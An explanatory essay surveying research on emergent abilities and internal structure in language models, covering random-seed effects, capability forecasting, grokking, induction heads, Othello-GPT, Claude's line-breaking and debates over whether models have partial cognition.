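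The survey also reports a case where the loss itself changed abruptly. Gu and colleagues mixed invented biographies into a large body of web text. When the biographies made up too small a share of the mixture, a model memorised almost none of them, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. Above a critical share it began to learn them, and a similar transition occurred as models got bigger. A harsh scoring rule can't explain these transitions, because loss gives partial credit for every token.

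Other evidence suggests that abilities improve gradually. Sun and Wang found no sharp transition in results for 1,186 models on six benchmarks or 4,569 models on six harder ones. But they pooled models that different developers had trained in different ways, so the average would look gradual even if each family improved suddenly at a different size.

### Differences between random seeds

Most graphs of ability against model size show one training run per size, because large models are expensive to train. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) asked what would happen if researchers trained many models of each size and changed only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training data.

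Researchers trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 random seeds for each model size. At many sizes, the runs fell into two groups, one that got most of the 40-digit sums right and one that got few or none. Depending on the seed, ability appeared either to rise steadily with size or to jump.

Suppose successful training runs score 90% and failed ones 5%, and the chance of success rises with model size from 30% to 45% to 60%. The average score then rises steadily, from about 31% to 43% to 56%. But if a researcher trains only one model of each size, the most likely result is 5%, 5% and 90%. The jump is real for those three models, but the odds of success rose gradually with size.

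Size still mattered. One-layer models never managed the longer sums, although they were perfect on lengths they had seen in training. Some runs first succeeded at three layers, but most succeeded only with more layers. Zhao and colleagues think three layers marks the minimum capacity needed for the task, and that a graph with one run per size would overestimate that minimum.

The two groups remained when the researchers used a smoother score, each model's loss on its worst token in each answer. They saw a similar split in models learning to turn statements into questions. To turn "The dog that can bark will run" into a question, a model must move "will" to the front, but a model that has learned a simpler rule moves the first auxiliary verb, "can". Of 80 six-layer models trained mostly on sentences that help teach the correct rule, most got every test sentence right, but some got every one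 wrong.

Training large language models hundreds of times was too expensive, so the researchers took two small Qwen models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, replaced some of the final weights with random numbers and trained the models further, using 80 seeds. When 10% of the training data consisted of MMLU-style questions, some of the smaller models scored close to zero and the rest scored at or above the 25% expected from guessing. The larger models all scored about 25% or more.

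This is better evidence about whether a model has learned the answer format than about what it knows. A model scores below 25% on MMLU mainly if it fails to answer with one of the four letters, and many of the "successful" models had learned little more than to give one. It is unclear how much luck matters for the largest models, since nobody trains hundreds of copies of them. But the study shows that a single jump between two models isn't enough to establish a size threshold.

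### Predicting an ability before it appears

If small models contain early signs of an ability, a better test should be able to find them. Snell and colleagues looked for these signs by fine-tuning. They used partly trained OpenLLaMA models with 3, 7 and 13 billion weights and described each ability with a bent line:

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

Here L is the model's pretraining loss, B is the score from guessing, A is how steeply the score rises, and E is the loss at which it starts to rise. Fine-tuning on examples of the task raised E, so weaker models began to score above guessing, and more examples raised it further. Snell and colleagues measured this shift for different amounts of fine-tuning data and extrapolated back to the few examples in an ordinary prompt to estimate when a model would acquire the ability without fine-tuning.

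They tested the method on four benchmarks, using only models that still scored no better than chance. Each estimate was within 0.1 of the true loss. In some cases, they could predict when an ability would appear in models trained with up to four times as much compute. That is useful, but it gives a developer little warning if the next model uses ten times as much.

van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, look much further ahead by giving the small models help. One method shows a model the first part of a worked solution, and another shows it the whole solution with some of the words hidden. In a third, a stronger model influences the choice of each token. More help raised the scores smoothly, even for models that scored close to zero without it. On GSM8K, models trained with up to 10²² operations got almost nothing right on their own. When the researchers showed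 them half the words of each solution, models trained with about a thousandth of that compute already scored above 7%.

Giving a model more help had a similar effect to making it larger, so the researchers could fit a single S-shaped curve to both and then set the help to zero. Using only models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations, they predicted the score of a model trained with 10²³, a thousand times more. Their prediction was within 3 percentage points of the true score, 25.9%, while an ordinary forecast from the same small models was 13 points too low. Across several model families and three benchmarks, their method reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

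Random seeds mattered here too. In the experiments that used a stronger model to help, the forecasts were off by an average of 3.3 points when the researchers trained several small models of each size with different seeds, and by 10.2 points when they used only one seed per size.

These results suggest that a small model can score zero and still have some of the ability. They don't show that people can predict every ability, because the method needs a list of problems with verified solutions, which nobody has for an ability that nobody has thought to test. Van Adrichem and colleagues also made their forecasts for models that already existed, and only one of their five model families was a series trained on a single recipe for this purpose.

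*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still treats the question of whether abilities appear suddenly as contested, and *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes in continuous measures taken inside the network. The best current reading is that scoring rules exaggerated many early jumps, some real bends and splits remain, and researchers can now forecast more of them than they could in 2022.

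### What a sudden jump would show

Each point on a graph of ability against size is a separate model with its own weights. Developers trained one model with 6 billion weights, which failed at addition, and another with 175 billion, which could add. The smaller model did not later gain the ability. Du and colleagues' graphs do follow single models over time, but training changed each model's weights between tests.

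Even a perfectly sharp jump in ability between a smaller model and a larger one would not show a model departing from its code, because each runs on its own weights. Such a jump is also no reason to expect that a model left running will cross a similar threshold by itself.

A sudden jump in ability would show a limit on prediction. Havlík interprets Schaeffer and colleagues' argument as saying that if people call an ability emergent because they couldn't predict it, and a different score makes it predictable, then the emergence was a mirage. On this reading, whether an ability counts as emergent depends partly on the forecasting methods available, so a better method can change the answer even if the model stays the same. The limit still matters in practice, because a developer who can't tell from small models whether the next one will be able to break into computers has to train and test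 it to find out.

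## Whether new structure forms inside the network

Benchmark scores are limited evidence of what happens inside a network. The scores could improve abruptly without any internal reorganisation, or rise smoothly while new structure forms. Researchers have to examine the network's weights and activations to tell which has happened.

### A stricter standard for emergence

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) argue in *Large Language Models and Emergence* that a surprising new ability is not enough to show emergence. They also require a coarse-grained description of the network, one that uses a few high-level variables to predict its behaviour without tracking individual weights and activations. Engineers similarly use bulk properties such as mass and pressure to predict how water flows, without following each molecule.

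They say that "emergence" typically applies when at least some of these conditions hold:

| Condition | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| Scaling | Adding more parts of the same general kind produces a new organisation with a simpler description |
| Criticality | The system changes rapidly or abruptly, like freezing water, and the new organisation allows a new description |
| Compression | The system uses compressed internal representations to work more accurately or efficiently |
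| Novel bases | The system finds a small "alphabet" of building blocks for encoding regularities |
| Generalisation | Abilities acquired on one task help to solve different tasks |

This is almost the reverse of Bedau's weak emergence, which requires that no shortcut exist. In Langton's ant, Bedau's definition fits the long irregular phase, while Krakauer and colleagues would be more interested in the predictable highway.

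They also distinguish two sources of complex structure. In "knowledge-out" emergence, simple parts following simple rules produce the structure. Quartz, for example, gets its electrical properties from silicon and oxygen atoms bonding under pressure, and nobody designed or selected the atoms for that purpose. In "knowledge-in" emergence, a system absorbs structure from complex surroundings, as brains, economies and language models do.

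Knowledge-in cases are harder to judge, because learning adjusts every part individually. A model might have complicated abilities only because its training text was complicated. At the extreme, it would contain a separate mechanism for every regularity in the text, and no simpler description of the model would exist. Krakauer and colleagues therefore hold that behaviour alone can't establish emergence in a language model. They find the existing evidence provocative but incomplete.

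### Addition on a circle

The clearest example of new structure comes from a tiny network. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add whole numbers modulo 113. This works like adding hours on a clock, where 9 + 5 gives 2, except that the numbers wrap around at 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7.

The researchers trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest. It soon got all the training sums right but still did badly on the others. After around 10,000 passes through the same training sums, its accuracy on the unseen ones rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

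This may be the documented case closest to the idea that a model trained repeatedly will start doing something new. For thousands of passes, the network seemed to have finished learning and to have only memorised its examples, but it then became able to do sums it had never seen.

Nanda and colleagues worked out from the weights how it did them:

1. It turns each number into an angle. For the number a and a frequency k, the angle is 2πka/113, and the network represents it by its sine and cosine.
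2. It adds the angles for a and b using standard identities, such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.
3. It scores every possible answer c by cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.

The main network in the study used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With only one frequency, some wrong answers would score almost as well as the right one. At frequency 14, for example, the right answer scores 1 and an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998. If all five frequencies count equally, the right answer scores 5 in total and that wrong answer scores about 1.4.

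When the researchers removed the five frequencies, the network did no better than chance, but removing all the others slightly improved its performance. The formula also accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. These results are strong evidence of compression and a novel basis, since five frequencies replace a table of thousands of sums. The evidence for generalisation is weaker, because the network learned to do new sums but not a different task.

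The circular method formed gradually, even though test accuracy rose suddenly. Nanda and colleagues tracked how well the network did with only the five frequencies and how badly it did without them. Both measures changed continuously before the jump. The network first memorised the training sums, then built the circular method while the memorised answers were still present. Weight decay, which constantly shrinks the weights during training, then removed the memorised answers. Test accuracy jumped during this last stage, when the circular method was already in place.

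*Clustering and Alignment* (2024) describes work by Zhong and colleagues, who found that transformers trained on the same task may use either this "Clock" algorithm or a different one called "Pizza", so the data didn't determine the method. Both algorithms reflect a regularity in the sums, but no training example described either one.

### A mechanism for repeating patterns

Language models trained on ordinary text also develop reusable mechanisms. Transformers contain attention heads, components that select earlier tokens and copy information from them. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studies induction heads, which continue repeated patterns. If B followed A earlier in the text, an induction head makes B more likely after the next A.

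This takes two steps. A head in an earlier layer attaches to each token some information about the token before it. When A appears again, the induction head in a later layer attends to the token marked as following A, which is B, and raises B's probability. This works even on random sequences, so it can't depend on a stored list of common word pairs. It can also mislead the model. After two mentions of "Mrs Dursley" in the opening of a Harry Potter book, models with induction heads became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter".

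The researchers followed 34 transformers through training. They measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, this difference rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 in models with more than one layer. A difference of 0.4 means that, on a geometric average, the model gives the correct 500th token about 1.5 times the probability it gives the correct 50th.

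Induction heads formed in the same period, and the training loss fell more steeply for a while, producing a visible bump in the loss curve. One-layer models showed none of these changes because the mechanism needs two layers. When the researchers altered the architecture so that a single layer could do both steps, one-layer models showed the improvement too.

Removing the induction heads from small models made only of attention layers eliminated almost all in-context learning. For large models, Olsson and colleagues had mainly correlational evidence, based on as few as 15 snapshots of a model during training. Some other change at the same time could have both produced the heads and improved in-context learning.

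More recent work supports the causal claim in somewhat larger models. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers switched off the induction heads in models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion weights. The two smaller models then did no better than chance on invented sequences of tokens. The largest became much worse but still beat chance, so it probably had other ways of finding the pattern. Switching off the same number of other heads had little effect.

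Researchers have even produced a coarse-grained description of how an induction head forms. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) proved that when a simplified transformer learns a minimal task, its weights stay within a 19-dimensional subspace of all possible weights. In their experiments, only three of those dimensions accounted for the head's formation. The time the head took to form grew with the square of the context length, so doubling the context would roughly quadruple the time.

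### A board inside Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. The legal moves therefore depend on who owns each disc, which a list of past moves doesn't directly show.

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) describes a small transformer, Othello-GPT, trained on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. Each token gave the square where a player had placed a disc, and the training data included neither the board nor the rules. In new games, the network's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. The researchers also trained a version on games that left out one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate was 0.02% on games that weren't in its training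 data, so memorisation alone can't explain its accuracy.

To test whether the network kept track of the board, researchers trained a probe, a small classifier that takes a network's activations as input. The probe had to label each square as black, white or empty. Its error rate was 1.7% at the best layer, compared with about 26% for a probe trained on an untrained network's activations.

Simpler probes, which could only take weighted sums of the activations, never got their error rate below 20% when trained to detect each disc's colour. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) credits a later study with finding a closely related representation that such probes can read. The network tracks which discs belong to the player about to move. These are black on one turn and white on the next, so a simple probe for colour fails.

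A probe might find information that the network doesn't use. Li and colleagues therefore changed the activations until the probe's output changed for one square, and compared the network's new predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Across 1,000 positions, the new predictions averaged 0.12 wrong or missing moves, compared with 2.68 for the original predictions. On another 1,000 positions that no legal game could reach, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59. *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations* (Baldwin, 2024) later got nearly perfect results with simpler edits.

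According to *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, the network works out the state of the board by combining many narrow rules. For example, one unit responds when a player has just moved to A4 and there are already discs on B4 and C4, and it pushes the network towards treating B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. This rule applies only to that part of the board and is sometimes wrong, so later layers have to correct it. The researchers couldn't rule out that the network had also learned a single concise algorithm.

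One commenter replied that a collection of local rules may be close to the best this architecture can do. The finished board appears only in the later layers, so the earlier layers can't use it when they process the next move.

Krakauer and colleagues accept Othello-GPT as a possible example of compression, but they doubt that its internal model is as simple as the first reports implied. They also see only weak evidence that the network uses this model. The heuristics are a good reason to doubt the model's simplicity, but the editing experiments are stronger evidence that the network uses it than Krakauer and colleagues allow. When researchers changed the board represented inside the network, the predicted moves changed as the rules of Othello require, even for impossible positions.

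Not all game-playing networks rely only on local rules. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found that the chess engine Leela Chess Zero internally represents future best moves, and that in some positions its output depends on these representations.

### Whether the board is coherent

Choosing legal moves is a weak test of whether a network has a coherent model of the board. For the 0.01% error rate, a prediction counts as correct if the network's top move is legal. In a position with ten legal moves, a network could pass by recognising only one of them. Krakauer and colleagues cite research showing that an accurate world model is very hard to recover, and call next-token prediction "a fragile metric".

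A stricter test comes from the theory of computation. Two sequences of moves lead to the same state if exactly the same continuations are possible after both. Othello players can sometimes reach the same position by making the same moves in a different order. A network with a coherent model of the board should then allow the same continuations after either order. A network that relies on many local rules could fail this test and still choose a legal move almost every time.

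The editing experiments compared predictions with the full set of legal moves, which is a more demanding test than checking only the top move, but they covered only the next move in the game.

### What a program does

Programs offer another test, because researchers can say exactly what each command means. In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, Jin and Rinard (2024) trained a model with 350 million weights on programs that move a robot around a small grid. Each training example showed five starting grids, the five resulting grids, and a program that turned one set into the other. It didn't show where the robot was between the start and end of the program.

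In the last quarter of training, the share of new tasks for which the model wrote correct programs rose from 25% to 92.4%. Over the second half of training, probes also became better at extracting the robot's position, direction and any obstacle ahead from the model's activations as it wrote.

However, the activations might have contained only a list of the commands so far, and the probes might have learned to calculate the robot's position from it. Jin and Rinard tested this by changing what the commands meant, for example so that "turn right" moved the robot forward, and training new probes on the same activations. If the activations only listed the commands, the probes should have learned the new meanings about as easily as the real ones.

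| Meaning of the commands | Simplest probe | Probe with one layer | Probe with two layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.2% | 79.1% | 82.3% |
| Left and right swapped | 57.3% | 76.7% | 80.6% |
| All five commands changed | 53.1% | 66.7% | 76.1% |

The original meanings were always easiest to extract, which suggests that the model had learned something about what the commands do. But the most powerful probe's accuracy fell by only about 6 percentage points when every command got a new meaning, so the probe must have computed a good deal itself. Jin and Rinard also didn't edit the represented position to see whether the model would write a different program, so their evidence that the model uses this information is weaker than the evidence from Othello-GPT.

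### How Claude breaks lines

The most detailed of these studies of a large commercial model, *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026), examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku performs the modest task of placing line breaks. Alexander cited this study for its helices. Much of the text that models learn from has lines of limited width. To predict where these lines end, a model has to estimate lengths in characters, although its input consists only of tokens.

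In one example, the limit is 50 characters and the current line has 42. Adding a space and "tin" would bring it to 46, which fits, but a space and "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the model should start a new line.

The model represents the number of characters so far on a helix-like curve, which is a type of manifold. Six dimensions capture 95% of the variation in the average activations for counts from 1 to 150. Certain attention heads rotate this curve so that a count slightly below the line width lines up with that width on a second curve. One head gives similar outputs whether 5 or 17 characters remain, so the model combines several heads that respond most strongly at different distances from the limit.

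The model then has to compare the space left with the length of the next word. It represents the two quantities along almost perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't.

The researchers tested this account by replacing the part of the activations that represented the current count with the average for a different count. The model then changed its predictions about where the line would end. Removing the six dimensions had a large effect only when the next token was a new line.

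The account also helped the researchers create an illusion for the model. Some of the heads that normally attend to the previous line break also respond to "@@", which marks sections in records of changes to computer code. Inserting "@@" without changing the line's length disrupted the model's prediction of a line break. Most of the 180 other two-character sequences they tested had only a moderate effect.

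A simplified version of the final comparison, using three dimensions, had an AUC of 0.91, which means it ranks a place where a line should break above one where it shouldn't 91% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. Gurnee and colleagues didn't explain how the model estimates the width from several earlier lines, or how it handles uncertainty and words made of several tokens.

This is a good coarse-grained description, but only of one narrow behaviour. Even here, Gurnee and colleagues could describe the counting geometrically but not how the model chooses the next word. Krakauer and colleagues quote earlier Anthropic research, which found that faithful descriptions of a model's mechanisms apparently require "an overwhelmingly large causal graph". For most of what large models do, nobody has yet found a description as simple as a curve in six dimensions.

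### How internal structure relates to the code

The circular method of addition is probably the best candidate for something that goes beyond a network's code, because no programmer wrote it and it didn't appear in any training example. But researchers found it by reading the weights, and the network could no longer add once they removed the relevant frequencies. If the description in terms of angles ever predicted a different answer from the network's arithmetic, the description would be wrong.

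Training built this structure because it helped with what training rewarded. *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023), which studied an even simpler network, suggests that once the training loss reached a certain level, learning the right features was the only way to lower it further. Nanda and colleagues also found that grokking didn't occur without regularisation, such as weight decay, which discourages large weights. The people who chose the objective and the weight decay may not have expected the network to use trigonometry, but the training program applied both as written.

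These findings are evidence against the view of Bender and her colleagues that a language model only stitches together pieces of its training text. Induction heads do something like stitching, but they use text from the current context, including sequences that were not in the training data. Othello-GPT's predictions depend on an internal representation of the board, which never appeared in its training data.

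This structure can also make a long run harder to predict. Olsson and colleagues note that in-context learning makes a model's behaviour hard to anticipate after a long context. Induction heads may be part of the reason that some models repeat their earlier mistakes. If so, the heads would be continuing a pattern, as training shaped them to do.

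## Whether such capabilities amount to partial cognition

A network that tracks an Othello board or adds numbers by rotating angles does more than repeat its training text. Whether it also thinks, even a little, depends on both what language models can do and what people mean by "cognition".

### Three ways of being partial

Cognition covers a family of capacities, including memory, reasoning, planning and the use of language. A system could have it partially in at least three senses:

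| Sense | Human example | What to look for in a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Some capacities but not others | Someone with severe amnesia who still reasons well | One ability works while a related one is missing |
| A capacity to a limited degree | A child who can add small numbers but not large ones | Success falls as problems get harder |
| A capacity only in some domains | A chess master with an ordinary memory for everything else | Success in one subject doesn't carry over to another |

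A model could be partial in all three senses. It might write well but remember nothing between conversations, follow a five-step argument but not a fifty-step one, and be better at programming than at judging whether a sofa will fit through a door.

In *Intuition Pumps and Other Tools for Thinking* (2013), the philosopher Daniel Dennett recommended a "sorta" operator for describing differences of degree. Evolution built minds gradually out of parts that understood nothing, so he saw no reason to expect a sharp line between things that understand and things that don't. Things in between sorta understand. The operator lets people ask how much of a capacity a model has without first deciding whether it has the real thing. But even a thermostat sorta believes that the room is cold, so "the model sorta thinks" rules out very little until someone names a capacity and a way to measure it.

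*Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models* (Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes formal linguistic competence (knowledge of a language's rules and patterns) from functional linguistic competence (the ability to use language to get things done). Functional competence draws on reasoning, factual knowledge and an understanding of other people. In the human brain, such abilities are at least partly separate from language. Some people with severe aphasia have lost most of their language but can still do arithmetic or play chess, and the brain's language areas respond little when people do sums. Mahowald and colleagues judged that the language models of the time had largely mastered formal competence but performed inconsistently on functional tasks.

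Their distinction is a problem for anyone who treats advanced language use as a sign of thought. Until recently, people met fluent language only in other people, who also think. In a language model, fluency by itself shows only formal competence. *From Word Models to World Models* (2023) makes the related point that people's models of the world are the basis of their cognition, not a "fragile byproduct" of language. Better evidence of thought would come from tasks that need reasoning or knowledge, however plain the prose. Current models do many such tasks, so the debate is now about how they do them.

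### The octopus argument

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) gives the best-known argument that language models don't understand language. In its thought experiment, two English speakers stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is good at statistics and learns which replies tend to follow which messages. It then cuts the cable and starts answering one of the islanders itself.

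The octopus handles small talk well. When the islander announces that she has built a coconut catapult, it can reply with the kind of praise that usually follows such news. Then a bear attacks her, and she asks how to defend herself with some sticks. The octopus can't help, because it has no idea what a bear or a stick is. Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only on linguistic form cannot learn meaning, which they define as a relation between words and something outside language.

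The argument contains a definition as well as a prediction that a system trained on text will fail when someone brings it a new practical problem. The prediction looks much weaker than it did in 2020, because people now ask chatbots about unfamiliar machinery and get usable advice. Bender and Koller could fairly reply that chatbots learned from an internet full of advice about bears, while the octopus had only two people's conversation to learn from.

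The definition is harder to test, because if meaning requires contact with things outside language, no success in conversation could show that a text-only system understands. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) argues that this challenge, which philosophers call symbol grounding, fails, though it leaves open whether models have the beliefs and desires that complex plans involve. Othello-GPT offers some support for this argument, since it learned to represent the board from lists of moves alone. But the moves in Othello completely determine the board, whereas no amount of text determines how heavy a coconut feels in the hand. Many current models also take in images, so the octopus is no longer a close comparison for them.

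### The case for full cognition

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever defend the opposite extreme in *Going Whole Hog* (2025), that sophisticated language models are full cognitive agents with understanding, beliefs, desires and intentions. They start from what anyone can observe, which is that ChatGPT answers questions and makes suggestions, rather than from a theory of the mind or the details of the software. They then argue that answering a question implies knowing something, knowing implies believing, and acting implies intending. On their view, anyone who accepts that the model really answers questions should also accept that it has these other capacities.

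Cappelen and Dever reject arguments of the form "it's just a next-token predictor", because a low-level description of a system doesn't show which high-level descriptions are false. Describing a person as a collection of cells, for example, doesn't show that the person can't think. They answer the objection that models make things up and reason badly by saying that people do too. When critics list things that models lack, such as a body, Cappelen and Dever argue either that models have them or that cognition doesn't require them.

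The argument's first step is its weak point. A railway timetable gives the time of the next train without knowing anything, so a critic can say that a chatbot "answers" only in that sense. Cappelen and Dever would reply that a timetable cannot hold a conversation. The difference is real, but to explain why it matters, they need to say more about what the system can do than that it answers.

The answer also depends on which system is supposed to have the beliefs. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) points out that a language model in the strict sense is a function from a sequence of tokens to probabilities for the next one. He thinks it is reasonable to say that such a function encodes knowledge, but misleading to say that something completely passive has beliefs. He also objects to reductionist readings of his earlier work. His concern is with how people use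 words, and he notes that they now also use "language model" for the larger systems built around the function.

Those larger systems have a better claim to partial cognition. Some agents store their observations, plans and goals as sentences, then use them to decide what to do. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that these agents meet the philosopher Jerry Fodor's conditions for having beliefs and desires, and that their language of thought is English. A wide range of other theories also imply that they have beliefs and desires. Psychofunctionalism may be an exception, because it defines mental states by the roles that scientists find them playing in human psychology, and an agent's internal workings are very different from a person's. So two people with different theories of belief could agree on every fact about how an agent works and still disagree about whether it has beliefs.

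Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz look inside the network instead. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), they treat understanding as a matter of seeing connections, and distinguish three levels:

- A model has conceptual understanding if it represents something's many appearances, such as a landmark's names in several languages, by a single direction in its activations.
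- It understands the state of the world if it connects such concepts into facts and keeps track of changes, as Othello-GPT does with its board.
- It has principled understanding if it replaces a collection of memorised facts with a method that connects them, as the small network did when it learned to add on a circle.

Testing for separate levels of understanding is more useful than arguing about the word "answer", because researchers can test each level and a model could reach one without the others. Beckmann and Queloz don't conclude that models understand as people do. A network often runs several mechanisms for the same task at once, with a principled method alongside a crude shortcut, so a correct answer doesn't show which mechanism produced it.

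### Capability without intelligence

Krakauer and colleagues grant that language models may have emergent capabilities but see no proof of emergent intelligence. They take intelligence to mean doing "more with less", whereas language models do more by using more. They compare the models with calculators, which contain many efficient methods and have long been better than people at arithmetic. Nobody calls a calculator intelligent, because it can't draw analogies between its methods or adapt one to a new purpose. A gifted mathematician is often poor at arithmetic but can explain a great deal with a few ideas. For example, physicists have used an inverse square law for gravity, electric charge, sound and light.

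Their best example is learning from instruction. Monkeys and people can both learn arbitrary associations between symbols by trial and error, and the training produces a similar pattern of activity across neurons in the hippocampus. A person can also acquire that pattern within minutes from a spoken explanation. Krakauer and colleagues say nobody has demonstrated an equivalent in a language model.

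Defenders of language models could question the standard. Krakauer and colleagues' definition of intelligence includes solving problems quickly and with little energy, so a system that solved every problem by enormous effort wouldn't qualify. But slow and wasteful thinking is still thinking, so a model could have partial cognition even if their definition of intelligence is a good one. Their argument is strongest against people who infer general intelligence from a long list of test scores.

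### Analogies in an altered alphabet

If analogy is the mark of intelligence, researchers can test language models for it. *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2023) compared GPT-3 with university students on several kinds of analogy problem. One was a text version of a well-known intelligence test in which people complete a grid of patterns. Another used letter strings: if "abcd" changes to "abce", what does "ijkl" change to? GPT-3 matched or beat the students in most settings, without any training on the tasks.

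Letter problems of this sort had been in print for decades, and the ordinary alphabet is common in training text. Lewis and Mitchell (2024) therefore tested GPT models with altered alphabets. (Melanie Mitchell is also one of the three people who made the calculator argument.) If *e* and *m* trade places, for example, *m* follows *d* and *e* follows *l*, so the rule "replace the last letter with the next one" turns "abcd" into "abcm" and "ijkl" into "ijke". A solver who relies on the familiar alphabet will answer "ijkm" to the second problem. People did about as well with altered alphabets as with the normal one, while the models' accuracy fell substantially.

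Webb and colleagues replied that the altered problems also test the ability to find positions in an unfamiliar list, and that language models are bad at this kind of counting. When the researchers let GPT-4 write and run small programs, it solved the altered problems about as well as people did.

Both groups are partly right. A model that sees the analogy but loses its place in the list has partial cognition in the sense that it has one component and lacks another. But people solved the problems without a computer, so the original comparison overstated how similar the model's performance was to theirs. The models in this dispute are now several generations old, and neither result shows how well current models do.

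### Reports about internal states

People can also think about their own thinking. A chatbot's descriptions of its own thoughts are weak evidence that it can do the same, since its training text is full of such descriptions. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic found a way to check some of these reports. He recorded the activation pattern for a concept, added it to a Claude model's activations in an unrelated conversation, and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. Because he had chosen the concept, he knew the right answer.

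At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the injected concept in about 20% of trials. It almost never reported an injected thought when there was none. In some successful trials it mentioned the injection before it had written anything related to the concept, so it couldn't have inferred the injection from its own output. This is good evidence of a limited and unreliable ability to report an internal state, but not evidence about whether the state feels like anything.

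Other reports are wrong. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) cite earlier Anthropic research in which a model's account of how it added two numbers had little to do with the method it used. They compare this with how people often invent plausible explanations for their own choices.

### A workspace inside Claude

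The most extensive study so far of whether a language model has something like accessible thoughts appeared in July 2026 and takes its central idea from neuroscience. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives the example of a reader whose brain adjusts posture and controls breathing without the reader noticing, but who can describe and reason about a plan for where to go shopping. According to global workspace theory, information becomes accessible in this way when it enters a shared workspace that many specialised processes can read.

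Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for an equivalent in Claude, mainly in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They wanted to find what the model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does so. If h is the list of activations at some layer and h_final is the list at the last layer, they calculated

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

Each entry of J gives how much a tiny change in one number at the earlier layer affects one number at the last layer, at the same point in the text or later. Averaging over 1,000 texts separates a general readiness to mention something from its effect in one context. Multiplying h by J and applying the model's usual final step gives a score for every token. The researchers call this tool the Jacobian lens. They use the term J-space for the space of activations that can be made by combining a few of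 the lens's directions.

When the model was given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers then swapped the amounts of the "spider" and "ant" directions in the activations, so that 3 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant", for example, would become 0.5 of "spider" and 3 of "ant". The model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with an unstated middle step, such swaps produced the matching new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

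Swapping "spider" for "ant" might change the answer only because the "ant" direction happens to contain some "6". To check, the researchers also swapped the answers directly. The animal swap took effect earlier in the network than the answer swap, by about 17% of the network's depth, which suggests that the model computes "spider" first and uses it to find the number.

The swaps did not affect everything. In another experiment, the model read a Spanish passage while the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space:

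| Task | Normal response | Response after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether an inserted French sentence changes the language | Yes | Yes |

The model evidently encoded the information in more than one form. It used the J-space to report the language or reason from it, but not to continue writing in it.

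A test with line lengths gave a similar result. When the model only had to continue a text with lines of limited width, no character counts appeared in the J-space, and swapping counts there didn't move the line breaks. When the researchers asked how long the lines were, number tokens appeared at twenty positions, and a swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. This bears on Krakauer and colleagues' point about instruction, because a sentence in the prompt changed which internal information the model could reason with. Unlike the spoken explanation given to people, though, the sentence didn't teach a new skill.

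In one test, the J-space held only 6–7% of the variation in the model's representation of a concept. Swapping that part for another concept's put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping everything else.

To see what depends on the J-space, the researchers removed its ten strongest directions at each position, across a range of layers, but kept those for the tokens the model was about to produce. Sonnet 4.5 could still classify the mood of a text and answer multiple-choice questions. But it became worse than an unmodified Haiku 4.5 at completing analogies, translating and answering questions with a hidden middle step. Its mathematics suffered much less when it could write out its reasoning, probably because the text then contained the intermediate results.

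This is the best evidence available for partial cognition, in the sense of having some of the component capacities of cognition. It identifies an internal store that the model uses for reasoning and reporting, and shows what fails without it.

### Responses to the workspace study

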